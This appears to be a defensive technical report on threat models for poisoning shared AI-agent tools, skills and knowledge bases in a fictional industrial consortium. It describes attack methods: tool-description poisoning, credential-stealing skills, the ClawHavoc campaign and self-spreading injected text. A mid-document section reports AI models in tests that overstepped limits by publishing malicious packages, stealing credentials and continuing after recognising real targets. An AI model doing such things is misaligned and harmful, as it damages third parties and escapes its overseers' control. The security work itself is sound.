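# Federated supply-chain poisoning of AI agents: threat models and defences across organisations

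## Agents that share tools and data across organisations

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly plans a step, carries it out with software tools and reads the result. Companies increasingly connect their agents to tools written by outsiders and to other firms' data and agents. In federated supply-chain poisoning, an attacker uses one of these shared tools, data sources or agents to compromise the agents of several organisations. For example, an attacker who alters a tool in a shared catalogue can reach every firm whose agent uses it. No single firm can inspect or repair the whole system.

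"Federated supply-chain poisoning" is a descriptive phrase rather than an established term. The nearest established category is "Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities", entry ASI04 in the 2026 list of agent risks from OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues common security flaws in software. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI04*, a security vendor's summary, describes agents that load models, tools, prompts and even other agents while they run, and that can be poisoned at each step. OWASP's category also covers a single firm that installs one bad tool. The word "federated" narrows it to items that several organisations share, so that more than one owner has to take part in the clean-up.

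Attacks on federated learning are one case of the wider problem of poisoning what organisations share, because the model is trained jointly. In federated learning, several parties train one model without pooling their data. Each trains on its own records and sends only the resulting changes in the model's parameters to a coordinator, which merges them. A malicious participant can submit corrupted changes, which then become part of the merged model. Most attacks on agents, however, need no training. *SoK* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents at run time, assumes an adversary who plants material where the agent will find it and never touches the model's parameters, the operator's instructions or the machines that host them.

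### Tools, skills and partner agents

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for Australia's industry department, distinguishes an agent's model from the harness around it. The model produces text. The harness is ordinary software that turns some of that text into actions, such as a database query or a purchase, and adds the results to the model's context, which is the text the model reads before producing the next step. The same context also contains the owner's standing instructions and the user's request.

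In prompt injection, a model wrongly follows text in data or messages as an instruction. Databases once had a similar weakness, which programmers fixed by sending the query and the values separately, so that a value could never be treated as a command. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that agent skills have no equivalent separation.

Agents commonly use outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Programs that offer tools through MCP are called tool servers. According to MCP's *Architecture* page, the application that hosts the agent runs several clients, and the servers may run on the same machine or elsewhere on the internet. Each client requests a list of tools from its server, which returns their names, input formats and plain-language descriptions, and the host passes these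 to the model. When the model calls a tool, the client forwards the call to the server, which runs the tool's code, and the result is added to the model's context.

A common protocol is attractive because it reduces the number of connectors firms have to write. If 25 firms each wanted to use the same 40 tools, they would need 25 clients and 40 servers instead of up to 1,000 separate connectors.

A skill supplies know-how instead of a connection. It is a folder with one compulsory file, SKILL.md, which opens with a name and a short description and continues with instructions in ordinary prose. The folder may also hold scripts and reference files. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025, and Li and colleagues count several dozen agent products that have since adopted it. They describe how a skill loads in three stages:

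- At start-up, the name and description of every installed skill go into the model's standing instructions.
- When the model judges from a description that a skill fits the request, the agent reads the full instructions into the context.
- If the instructions call for it, the agent reads further files or runs a bundled script. The script's source code never enters the context. Only its output does.

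The runtime, the program in which the agent runs, determines whose permissions the script has. The same skill runs in an isolated environment on Anthropic's Claude API but with the user's full local privileges under Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code now also offers isolation modes. A skill can declare which tools it needs, but the standard does not require runtimes to limit it to those tools. Claude Code applies the declaration, while Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, does not read it.

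Li and colleagues compare ChatGPT Plugins (OpenAI's extension mechanism of 2023–2024), MCP and skills, and find that each offers less protection than the one before. A plugin ran only on its provider's servers, could do only what its typed manifest listed, and had to pass a review before publication. MCP kept typed inputs but allowed local servers and dropped the compulsory review. Skills dropped the typed interface as well. The researchers based their ratings on their own reading of specifications and documentation, so the ratings show where protections are missing, not how often attackers exploit the gaps. Plugins also failed commercially, partly because they were hard to write and could not express a long procedure, whereas people use skills for the same flexibility that makes them less secure.

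Agents and their operators find tools and skills in a catalogue called a registry, and find other firms' agents through agent cards. Agent cards are part of the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), an open standard that lets agents with different owners delegate work to one another. According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, a firm publishes the card at a fixed location on its website. The card must contain a name, a description, a version, the addresses at which the agent can be reached and a list of "skills", which here means advertised abilities, not folders of instructions. Login methods and a digital signature are optional.

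The Agentic AI Foundation, the Linux Foundation body that governs MCP and the skill format, describes three further objects in A2A. A task is a unit of work with an identifier and a state, a message carries text or data about the task, and an artifact is what the task produced. The protocol treats the other agent as opaque, so its tools, memory, model and plan stay hidden. This is a sensible commercial default for two companies that trade with each other, but it also means that a firm cannot see the suppliers of the agent it deals with.

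### One order, step by step

In this fictional example, twenty-five firms in the industrial parts trade have formed a consortium. A jointly funded secretariat runs a registry of about 40 tools and skills, and a knowledge base where members record equivalent parts, delivery problems and pricing conventions. Outside software companies wrote many of the tools. Each firm runs its own agents: quoting agents answer price requests, ordering agents commit to purchases, and shipping agents book transport.

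Such a consortium is somewhat ahead of common practice. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of Australian and other industry representatives and found that, as of mid-2026, companies rarely connect agents to one another by design. Where agents already deal with other firms, those firms are often still represented by people. For example, Pactum's agents negotiate with suppliers on behalf of Walmart, but the suppliers' human staff respond.

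Suppose a buyer at a pump maker asks the firm's ordering agent for 400 shaft seals by Friday. Before she types her request, the model's context contains descriptions of the installed skills and of the tools on connected servers, which come from outside the firm. The model matches her request to a skill for buying seals, and the agent reads the skill's full instructions. These direct it to run a bundled script that translates the pump maker's part numbers into the suppliers' numbers. Unless the runtime confines it, the script runs on the pump maker's machine with the permissions of the account that runs the agent. The script returns only the translated part numbers to the model, with no record of how it produced them or what else it did.

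The agent then calls a price-comparison tool. A software company runs the tool's server on its own computers and controls the code. The pump maker is exposed through the data it sends, which may include an access token, and through the text it receives. If the pump maker had installed the same server locally, the code could read whatever the agent's account can read.

The agent next searches the knowledge base and retrieves a note, written by a bearing distributor, that a newer seal replaces the discontinued one in the request. This step runs no code from another member, but the note determines what the pump maker will order.

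Finally, the agent reads a seal supplier's agent card and sends the supplier's quoting agent a task. The quoting agent runs on the supplier's systems with the supplier's permissions, and the pump maker's message enters its context, so each company is exposed to the other. The supplier's side arranges transport with a haulier's shipping agent. The pump maker receives an artifact with a price and a delivery date, but learns nothing about the tools the haulier's agent used to produce the date.

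During this one order, text from at least four outside authors entered the pump maker's context: the skill's author, the software company, the distributor and the supplier. Outside code ran with the pump maker's own permissions only once. A security review of installed code would have covered only the script.

### Dependencies that arrive at run time

A dependency is anything outside a program that the program needs in order to work. In ordinary software, a developer names the library, a build system resolves the name to one exact file, and a reviewer can check that file before anyone uses it. An agent assembles many of its dependencies after it starts work. Yang and colleagues compare the two kinds of supply chain on five points, and the last column of the table extends the comparison to the consortium.

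| | Static chain (ordinary software) | Dynamic chain (agents) | In the fictional consortium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moment of choice | Build or deployment | While the agent works | The model selects the price tool after the buyer's request |
| What counts as a dependency | Libraries and binaries | Data in context, interfaces, tools | The distributor's note on equivalent seals |
| Shape | No loops | Feedback loops | An agent records a late delivery, and other firms' agents later read the record |
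| Where an attack works | Flaws in code | The meaning of text | A description that makes a tool look like the best match |
| Upstream source | A verified vendor | Whatever the agent consults | Another member, or a company outside the consortium |

A conventional application has a finite list of dependencies, which security teams can scan. An agent can choose dependencies while it runs, so nobody can list them all in advance. Yang and colleagues call an agent's supply chain open-ended, since a retrieved page can introduce the next dependency. In their example, an AI travel agent searches for hotels in Berlin, finds a blog that mentions a corporate discount, and downloads and runs a software library that the blog recommends. Nobody could have vetted that library at deployment because nobody knew the agent would use it.

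Plain text is a dependency when changing it changes what the agent does. *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (2026) tested this with adversarial variants of skills that differed from the originals only in their descriptions. Four models chose between original and variant, and they picked the variant in 77.6% of paired trials, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference. This shows that whoever writes a skill's description can influence which code runs without changing the code. The variants were functionally equivalent to the originals, so the figure does not measure harm.

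Feedback loops may be the hardest property to manage. A faulty entry in a knowledge base can lead an agent to take a wrong action and record it. That record then becomes a source for other agents, attributed to a reputable member organisation. A faulty software library, by contrast, does not usually alter its supplier's code.

The contrast is smaller in practice. Ordinary developers also install packages from strangers, and Yang and colleagues observe that common package managers can run arbitrary code during installation, so "verified vendor" overstates the safety of static supply chains. An operator can also restrict an agent to a fixed set of approved tools, which moves most of the choice of tools back to deployment. However, the operator cannot fix the text those tools return in advance, because it is new on every call and an agent that could not read new text would be of little use.

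### Three tiers of governance

How much a firm can do about supply-chain poisoning depends on who else has authority over the system. Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the *minimum* common governance that binds any two interacting agents.

Under singular governance, one organisation sets every agent's objectives and permissions, controls the medium they communicate through, and can stop or roll back the whole system. The pump maker would be in this position if it owned all the quoting, ordering and shipping agents. Outside tools could still be malicious, but one security team could trace the damage through one set of logs.

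In the federated tier, several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment under agreed rules. A binding agreement between the organisations covers matters such as liability and disputes, and a technical layer provides common message formats, identities and monitoring. A member can no longer examine the agents it deals with or test the combined system by itself. Its logs stop at its own boundary, so no one can reconstruct an incident unless the members have arranged to join their records. It also loses the ability to undo actions by itself. Once an ordering agent has committed to a purchase and the supplier has shipped, reversal requires the supplier's cooperation or a dispute procedure, and both work at human speed.

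Open environments also lack the agreement that binds members of a federation. Agents meet unknown counterparties over public infrastructure, and no authority has the standing to issue identities to all of them or to order a shutdown. Reid and colleagues advise treating any counterparty as potentially hostile, however cooperative it seems. In their hypothetical case, a popular community-maintained tool server begins to return hidden instructions along with its normal data, and within hours the instructions affect dozens of organisations that have no business with one another. The server's operator does not know who its users are, whereas a federation member at least has a list of the other members and, if the founders wrote it into the agreement, a duty to warn them.

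*Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2026) divides the field differently, into single agents, closed multi-agent systems under unified control, and open systems in which agents from many developers work together. A consortium fits neither the closed nor the open category well, because it has a membership list but no unified control. Reid and colleagues give consortia their own category, and their scheme is more useful for working out who can apply a given defence.

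Firms can misjudge which tier they are in. Reid and colleagues warn that a service built for human customers leaves the singular tier as soon as a customer sends an agent instead. The consortium could make a similar mistake. Its members have signed an agreement, but the company behind the price-comparison tool may not have, and the developers of the libraries the tool uses have not. Relations between members are therefore federated, but part of what they share comes from the open tier.

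### What crosses a company boundary

The inventory below lists what passes between firms in the fictional consortium. "Alone" means without help from the secretariat, a partner or a supplier.

| Item | Who controls it | What a receiving firm can do alone | What it cannot do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry listing | The publisher writes it; the secretariat accepts or removes it | Ignore it | Remove it for the other members |
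| Remote tool server | The software company that runs it | Disconnect, or send it less | Inspect the code that is running today |
| Skill or locally installed tool server | Its author, until the firm takes a copy | Read, confine or delete its own copy | Delete the copies at 24 other firms |
| Knowledge-base entry | The member that wrote it; the secretariat runs the store | Filter what its own agents retrieve | Find out which other agents acted on it |
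| Agent card | The partner firm | Decline to deal with the agent | Establish from the card that the agent does what it advertises |
| A2A message or artifact | The sending firm, until it sends | Check the content before acting | See which tools and data produced it |
| Order or booking | Both parties, once they commit | Require a person's approval beforehand | Reverse it |
| Underlying language model | The model's provider | Choose another for its own agents | Learn which models its partners use, unless the rules require disclosure |

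The model, the last item, is easy to leave out because no member thinks of it as shared. Reid and colleagues expect firms in a federation to use the same few commercial providers without planning to. If most of the 25 firms run their agents on one model, a sentence that misleads the pump maker's agent has a fair chance of misleading the others.

Wibowo and Polyzos recommend treating every memory store as a trust boundary, with access controls on what goes in and validation of what comes out. The secretariat can control who writes to the consortium's knowledge base, but each firm should validate the entries it retrieves, because only that firm knows what its agent is about to do with them.

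## Writing the threat model

A threat model is a written account of what could go wrong in a system, who could cause it, and which protections the defenders assume are in place. Members of a federation need one because each relies on defences that others run. Tools go unscanned if the pump maker believes the secretariat scans them all while the secretariat believes each member does its own scanning.

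A threat model also has to be specific. *When Safe Agents Fail Together* (2026), a survey of 197 works by Rui Yang and colleagues (not the Yang group cited in the previous section), says that a threat model for a multi-agent system must state the attacker's position, capabilities and persistence, and the party and property to protect. "Tools may be malicious" is too vague. A better entry would read: "Someone who takes over the price-comparison company's publishing account can falsify the prices that all 25 members see until the secretariat removes the tool."

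### Six entries, in order

A workable order is assets, trust boundaries, attackers, entry points, assumptions and harms, since each entry draws on the ones before it.

Assets are what the members could lose. In the consortium they include the ordering agents' authority to spend money, the access tokens that agents send to outside tools, each firm's confidential prices, the accuracy of the knowledge base, and the members' ability to keep trading. It helps to write an owner's name beside each asset. The accuracy of the knowledge base has no obvious owner, because the secretariat runs the knowledge base but cannot judge whether a newer seal really replaces an old one. The consortium should decide who owns it before an incident.

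*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) places a trust boundary wherever content, authority or state moves between parties with different privileges or different grounds for trust. It lists seven crossings. Material reaches the agent from outside content, a retrieval system and stored memory. The agent also connects with its tools, its runtime and other agents. The seventh crossing occurs when a developer takes a component from a registry. Transfers of authority are easy to overlook. Once the price-comparison tool has the pump maker's access token, the software company can do whatever the token permits.

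The threat model lists attackers third, sorted by what each controls at the start. Because they differ so much, the next subsection describes each one separately.

Each entry point in the threat model needs two locations, the place where an attacker inserts material and the place where it takes effect. Truong-Le and colleagues found that insertion and effect often occur at different times and in different components. Before the material can take effect, an agent has to come across it and treat it as an instruction or as evidence. In the consortium, a false note about a discontinued seal could sit in the knowledge base for months until some firm needs that seal. The attacker would have inserted the note at the bearing distributor, but the loss would occur at the pump maker, so investigators using a threat model that lists only one location would go to the wrong company.

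Assumptions cover everything the defenders have decided not to worry about, such as whether the model's provider is honest. Each assumption needs a person who checks it. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what can happen when nobody does. Anthropic was testing its Claude models in environments built by Irregular, an outside evaluation company, and told the models that they had no internet access. The models did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, and neither company noticed for months.

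The last part of the threat model lists the harms. For each one, Rui Yang and colleagues suggest removing the connection between the participants and checking whether the effect persists. A malicious skill could steal the pump maker's token even if the firm belonged to no consortium, and the firm can defend against this alone. If the skill then uses the token to write to the knowledge base and misleads other members, the connection has amplified the harm. Collective harms, such as price collusion between two suppliers' agents, cannot occur without the connection. Only the amplified and collective harms need joint rules.

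The threat model also goes out of date. Rui Yang and colleagues treat membership as part of a system's security state, so the consortium should revise the model when a firm joins or leaves and when a tool gains a new permission.

### Attackers, by what they control

Rui Yang and colleagues distinguish four starting positions for an attacker: outside the system, at its user interface, inside it as a participant, and in control of shared infrastructure. The consortium needs finer distinctions, because two attackers in the same position can require different defences.

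A malicious publisher builds a tool or skill to attack its users. It controls the code, the description and every later update, but it starts without a reputation. It may also wait before attacking. Yang and colleagues describe backdoored agents that performed their normal tasks as well as before and misbehaved only when a trigger appeared, so good behaviour in a trial is weak evidence that a publisher is honest.

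A hijacked publisher is an honest company whose account or build system an intruder has taken over. The intruder immediately gains the company's reputation and installed base, and perhaps its signing keys. The consortium's reviewers did their work properly, but they reviewed the earlier, harmless version.

A compromised member poses the same problem among the 25 firms. The attacker holds a genuine member's credentials, so the attacker's messages pass every identity check. The member does not know it has been compromised and will normally help once told.

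A dishonest member sends authentic messages under its own name and breaks the rules for commercial gain. *Seven Security Challenges in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical drug company's agent that advises a hospital's diagnostic agent. The company's agent poses as a senior medical director and invents clinical guidelines to promote the company's expensive products. A parts distributor could more subtly record its own seals as the best replacement for everyone else's, and other members would find it hard to tell such an entry from an honest opinion. Reid and colleagues, whose governance tiers the previous section used, exclude cases in which the people behind an agent break the agreed rules. A consortium that builds on their framework must therefore add the dishonest member to its own threat model.

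The registry operator here means the secretariat, one of its employees, or an intruder in its systems. This attacker controls what members can find, in what order, and which warnings they receive. Members may struggle to recover from an attack because they would normally learn of a bad tool from the secretariat.

The last outside attacker can only plant data. It has no account and publishes no tool, so it writes in places agents are likely to read, such as a product manual, a web page or a forum. A customer who sends requests to a member's quoting agent has slightly more control, because the agent has to read them. Yang and colleagues cite an attack that used only ordinary queries to write malicious records into an agent's long-term memory.

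The table fills in the threat model for the consortium. Its last row is an attacker that no outsider controls.

| Attacker and what it controls | Boundary and entry point | Asset and harm | Assumption to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious publisher: its own tool, description and updates | Registry to member, through a new listing | Access tokens, stolen from each firm that installs the tool | Reviewers would notice |
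| Hijacked publisher: an approved tool and its reputation | Tool to agent, through an update or altered output | Money, because members overpay | An approved tool stays as it was |
| Compromised member: a genuine member's agent and credentials | Agent to agent, through messages and shared records | Spending authority, through false orders | A valid login means that the member sent the message |
| Dishonest member: its own agent and records | Agent to agent, through messages and shared records | Accuracy of the knowledge base, and the business that follows from it | Firms that signed the rules obey them |
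| Registry operator: listings, rankings, removals and warnings | Registry to every member | Ability to trade, at all 25 firms together | The secretariat's staff and accounts are sound |
| Outsider: text that an agent may read | Outside content to context | Confidential prices, or an order for the wrong part | Agents treat retrieved text only as information |
| A member's own agent: everything its account can reach | Agent to tools, registries and partners | Partners' systems, and the member's liability for them | Agents stay within their task |

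### Agents that attack without instruction

Several findings from 2026 justify the last row. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during the misconfigured tests described above. The testers had asked the models to break into a fictional company and retrieve a hidden piece of information, but had not meant them to target real companies.

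One of the three incidents was a supply-chain attack. A model named Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one that belonged to a security company Mythos 5 had no prior information about. The model obtained the company's credentials and used them to enter more of its infrastructure. Early in the run, the model had written in its reasoning that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet connection was real, but it then concluded that it was still in a simulation.

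Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found the incidents in six of them. Neither of the two victims it had reached had noticed anything. In a later, wider review, Anthropic counted four incidents and found no others of similar or worse severity. The company considers the July cases closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because the models had false information about where they were. However, one older model recognised that its target was real and carried on in all four of its runs. Only the newest of the three models stopped when it reached that conclusion.

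A second case did not depend on a misconfiguration. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations across 10 of the runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The software developer Simon Willison highlights one example in which an agent tried to get a hidden instruction accepted into a software project and used a second agent that posed as a code reviewer. He finds the incident unsurprising because AISI had deliberately provided internet access and switched off the model developers' safeguards against cyber misuse.

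In September, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carries out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. The test used simulated maintainers of open-source software, according to *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article from the software-security company Socket. Socket also describes a separate simulation of 54,218 tasks, in which Astra drew fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol (34 compared with 73). A model can therefore misbehave less overall but carry out one kind of attack more often. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a similar caution that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

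The consortium can't use this evidence to estimate how often its own agents would misbehave. The real incidents happened while agents were working on hacking exercises with safeguards off, and a quoting agent's job is very different. But the incidents show that an agent can attack parties its owner never named. Such an agent holds valid credentials, and there is no outside attacker to deter or block. The most useful precaution at this stage is to list what each agent could do if it misbehaved. For example, if the pump maker's ordering agent can publish to the registry, the firm should include that in the list and ask why an ordering agent needs that permission.

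### What the published models cover

Yang and colleagues' threat model is the closest published match for attacks through tools and data. They call the attacker the "man in the environment", in contrast to the man in the middle, who intercepts messages between two honest parties. Encryption protects against interception but not against a polluted source, because the agent still receives exactly what the source sent. Whatever the attacker plants stays dormant until an agent retrieves it.

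They divide attacks through tools into three phases:

- In discovery, the agent turns a need into the name of a tool. An attacker makes it choose the wrong one, for instance with a misleading description or by registering a plausible name that models tend to invent.
- In implementation, the runtime loads the code behind the name. The agent has chosen correctly, but the code, or a package that it installs, is malicious.
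- In invocation, the tool runs. Both tool and code may be genuine, and the attacker misuses the agent's authority or changes the values that the agent passes to the tool.

Yang and colleagues write a tool invocation as Invoke(T, θ, C) → (o, Δ), where T is the tool, θ the values passed to it, C the context in which it runs, including credentials, o the output and Δ the side effects. When the pump maker orders seals, θ includes the quantity, C includes the firm's purchasing account, o is the confirmation, and Δ is the obligation to pay. An attacker who manipulates the agent into ordering 4,000 seals instead of 400 can do damage through a genuine tool, which is why Yang and colleagues consider signed components insufficient.

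They also describe how an attack spreads by itself, without needing a software flaw. If one agent's side effects contain a copy of the malicious text and a second agent later reads them, the second agent can repeat the process. In one experiment they cite, researchers got an email agent to forward such text through its normal, authorised functions.

This model's weakness for a consortium is that it treats everything outside the agent as "environment". It does not distinguish a bearing distributor with a contract and a duty to help from an anonymous forum user. It treats the registry as a place where attackers publish, and does not cover the case where the registry's operator is the attacker.

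Ko and colleagues start from relations between organisations instead. By default they assume one malicious or corrupted agent that can see only the messages it is entitled to see. They identify seven challenges:

1. Unvetted grouping: agents form teams during a task, possibly with members that nobody has examined.
2. Collusion: agents with different owners coordinate secretly, perhaps through signals hidden in ordinary invoices.
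3. Conflicting incentives: each agent serves its owner, and no common authority verifies identities or settles conflicts.
4. Self-tuning: firms exchange training updates, and a poisoned one spreads.
5. Obscured provenance: separate logs hide the source of a bad decision.
6. Context bypass: several harmless answers add up to a secret.
7. Confidentiality against integrity: a company that processes only encrypted data cannot vouch for the result.

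Context bypass is a useful addition because it requires no malicious component. In Ko and colleagues' example, a contractor asks a payroll agent for the highest salary in a department, then asks a personnel agent which employee there earns the most. Each answer may be acceptable on its own, but together they disclose one person's pay. A competitor could learn a consortium member's discount in the same way, by asking the secretariat's agent one question and a supplier's agent another.

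The assumption of a single corrupted agent is modest enough that the consortium cannot dismiss it as far-fetched. It fits collusion less well, and the researchers acknowledge that a coalition would make some attacks easier. They illustrate attacks with scenarios rather than experiments, and they propose three metrics for each challenge, such as the share of messages between companies that carry a valid signature, but report no measured values. Their attackers are mostly agents, so a poisoned price tool that 25 honest agents use has no obvious place in the list. However, a corrupted agent can reasonably stand in for a member's agent that attacks without instruction, because its partners need the same protection whatever the cause.

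OWASP's entry on agentic supply chains, ASI04, covers the tools that Ko and colleagues largely omit, and it works well as a checklist of what an agent may load while it runs. But it applies equally to one firm and to 25, so it does not specify who may remove a tool for everyone or how to tell whether the registry's operator is trustworthy. The consortium has to add these points. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues, 2025) has a similar limit because it sorts attacks by technique. It groups more than thirty attacks under input manipulation, model compromise, system and privacy attacks, and protocol vulnerabilities. A hijacked publisher might use techniques from several of these groups, and the defender still has to work out what that publisher can reach.

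It makes sense for the consortium to combine them, applying the three phases to each tool and the seven challenges to each relationship between members, and using ASI04 to check for omissions. The registry operator needs its own entry.

### Sixteen frameworks scored against 193 threats

A firm that would rather adopt an existing framework can consult *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, in which Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) scored 16 security frameworks as part of a response to NIST, the US standards institute. They wrote a technical description of multi-agent systems in 86 chapters, then prompted a generative AI model to find threats in it that do not arise with a single model. A certified specialist in agent systems reviewed the resulting 1,700 or so candidates for plausibility. The final list has 193 threats in nine categories, and each framework received a score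 on a three-point scale for every threat.

OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative had the highest coverage, at 65.3%. That score is for the whole initiative, not ASI04, and none of the nine categories is devoted to supply chains. OWASP also led for the design phase, while a toolkit from the US Defense Department's digital and AI office led for development and operation. Across all frameworks, mean scores were lowest for the unpredictability of agents' behaviour (1.231) and data leakage (1.340). Five of the threats were not addressed by any framework.

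OWASP's overall coverage of 65.3% seems incompatible with Nguyen and colleagues' statement that no framework achieves majority coverage of any single category. The scale may run from 1 to 3, and the percentage may be the average score divided by 3. In that case, 65.3% means an average of 1.96, just below the 2 that the study sets as its minimum, and a framework that addressed nothing would still get 33%. If the scale were adjusted so that such a framework got 0%, OWASP's coverage would be about 48%. This is an inference from the published numbers, but it is a reason not to read 65.3% as "two-thirds of threats covered".

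The score also measures what documents discuss, not whether their advice works, and there is less evidence on whether it works. Truong-Le and colleagues collected 660 cases in which a source links a particular safeguard to a particular attack. Only 278 of these links (42%) had been directly assessed.

### One gate or twenty-five

If an attacker offers the same malicious tool to all 25 members, and each firm independently has a 2% chance of wrongly admitting it, the chance that at least one firm admits it is 1 − 0.98^25, or about 40%. There is about a 31% chance that exactly one firm admits it and a 9% chance that two or more do.

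Now suppose the secretariat reviews the tool for everyone, with the same error rate. The tool gets through only 2% of the time, but when it does, it reaches all 25 firms. The expected number of compromised firms is 25 × 0.02 = 0.5 under both arrangements.

The two have equal averages but are not equally attractive. If one pump maker has to stop trading for a week, its competitors can take over its orders, but no one can do so if all 25 firms stop. The common gate replaces frequent small losses with rare large ones, and a large loss becomes more likely as attackers keep trying. With ten malicious tools a year, the chance that at least one passes the common gate is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%.

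The 40% holds only if the firms make their mistakes independently. In practice they may use the same scanner or ask the same language model to read the code, and then they will tend to make the same mistakes. Twenty-five reviews with the same scanner work much like a common gate but cost more. Suppose the firms effectively share one verdict in half of all cases and judge independently in the other half. The chance that at least one firm admits the tool falls to about 21%, but the chance that all of them admit it rises from almost zero to 1%.

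The calculation changes much more when one infected firm can reach others, for example through the knowledge base. Let q be the probability that an infected firm passes the compromise to any other given firm. A firm stays safe only if its own reviewers reject the tool and none of the other 24 firms both admits the tool and passes the compromise to it. The expected number of compromised firms is 25 × [1 − 0.98 × (1 − 0.02q)^24].

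| Chance of passing it to a given member (q) | Expected compromised firms, separate reviews | Expected compromised firms, common gate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1% | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 10% | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 5.8 | 0.5 |
| 100% | 9.9 | 0.5 |

The common gate's figure stays the same because either all the firms already have the tool or none does. The figures for separate reviews count only one round of spreading, so they are too low for most values of q. Once q exceeds 1/24 (about 4%), each infected firm infects more than one other on average, and further rounds can carry the compromise through much of the group. Ko and colleagues propose a related metric, the share of agents affected by each attack that gets past the filters, which a consortium could measure in a simulation before relying on any value of q.

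In a well-connected consortium, then, each firm's safety depends on its least careful partner, which favours a common gate or at least a common minimum standard. The main argument against a common gate is that attackers have more to gain from studying it. If q is 10%, the common gate is the better choice only if its error rate is below about 6.6%. A determined attacker who can submit harmless-looking variants until one passes might push the error rate above that threshold. A common gate also gives the registry operator more power to do harm.

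The consortium could use both central and local review. If the secretariat and the individual firms each miss the malicious tool 2% of the time, independently of one another, the chance that at least one firm ends up with it is 0.02 × 0.40, or 0.8%. The expected number of compromised firms before any spreading falls from 0.5 to 0.01. This fifty-fold improvement requires local reviewers to look for things the secretariat's reviewers could have missed, since a firm gains almost nothing by running the secretariat's scanner a second time.

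## Vetting tools and skills before they are admitted

Before the secretariat admits a component to the registry, its reviewers have to check the component's metadata and written instructions as well as its scripts and dependencies, because an attacker can put something harmful in any of them. Each takes effect at a different moment and needs its own check.

Metadata is the first part of a tool to affect the model. As the first section described, the model reads it before the user asks for anything, and an appealing description can make the model choose one tool over another. A description can also contain instructions. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a technical report from the Chinese company Tencent, explains that a model reads a tool's description as trusted context, so whoever writes it can steer the model. Security researchers call this tool poisoning. In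 the consortium, the description of a simple unit converter could tell ordering agents to prefer one distributor's seals. This might work even if no agent ever ran the converter.

Written instructions can direct the agent to use abilities it already has, such as reading files and sending messages, so a malicious skill needs no malicious code. They can also change the agent itself. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, a public marketplace, and found 12 that targeted the agent's goals, identity or rules. One changed the agent's purpose to serving the attacker's project and spreading it to other agents.

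A skill's scripts can do harm that is not visible to the model, and so can programs that the skill downloads or that the user installs by following its documentation. A reviewer who reads only the skill's folder never sees those programs.

Attackers can also split an attack across several parts of a skill. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill for editing presentations whose instructions require the agent to run a backup script after an edit. The script uploads the presentation to an outside server. The instruction looks routine, and many legitimate scripts upload files, so a reviewer has to read the instruction and the script together.

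Most attackers so far have wanted credentials or a way to run their own software on the victim's machine. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) sorts 82 hidden malicious skills by main goal. Of these, 34 were malicious installers, and credential theft was the other common goal.

### The ClawHavoc campaign

Users can extend the AI agent OpenClaw with skills from the ClawHub marketplace. In early February 2026, Oren Yomtov, a researcher at the security company Koi, audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub using his own OpenClaw agent. According to Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026), 341 were malicious, and 335 of these appeared to come from a single campaign.

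The 335 skills worked in nearly the same way. Each had professional-looking documentation for a useful task, such as summarising YouTube videos or tracking a cryptocurrency wallet. The prerequisites section linked to a helper program that the user had to install first, and anyone who followed the link installed malware. On Apple computers this was Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent by the month to collect stored passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys that developers use to log in to servers.

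The attackers made their skills easy to find mainly by publishing many near-copies on popular subjects, including 111 cryptocurrency tools and 57 YouTube utilities. They also gave 29 skills names resembling that of ClawHub's own command-line tool, to catch people who mistyped it. Koi does not report any manipulation of ClawHub's rankings. The attackers may not have needed it, since a search on one of these subjects had a good chance of returning one of their skills.

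The remaining six skills used other methods. Two offered a working search of prediction markets, but running an ordinary search also gave the attacker remote control of the machine. Another, disguised as a weather tool, sent the agent's stored credentials to an outside address.

By 16 February, ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills and Koi had counted 824 malicious ones, some of which posed as security scanners. Li and colleagues cite a count of at least 1,184 skills for the February campaign. They also describe a later campaign that ran throughout July 2026, reached more than 1.7 million installations, and collected cloud credentials and developers' keys.

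The ClawHavoc attackers kept their malware outside the skills, so a scan of a skill's folder could not have found the malware itself. The consortium could have kept out the whole campaign by refusing any component that needs software not included in the submitted package.

### Why the counts differ so much

Koi's audit puts the share of malicious skills at 11.9%. That is about 75 times the share in *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which confirmed 157 malicious skills (0.16%) among 98,380 collected weeks earlier.

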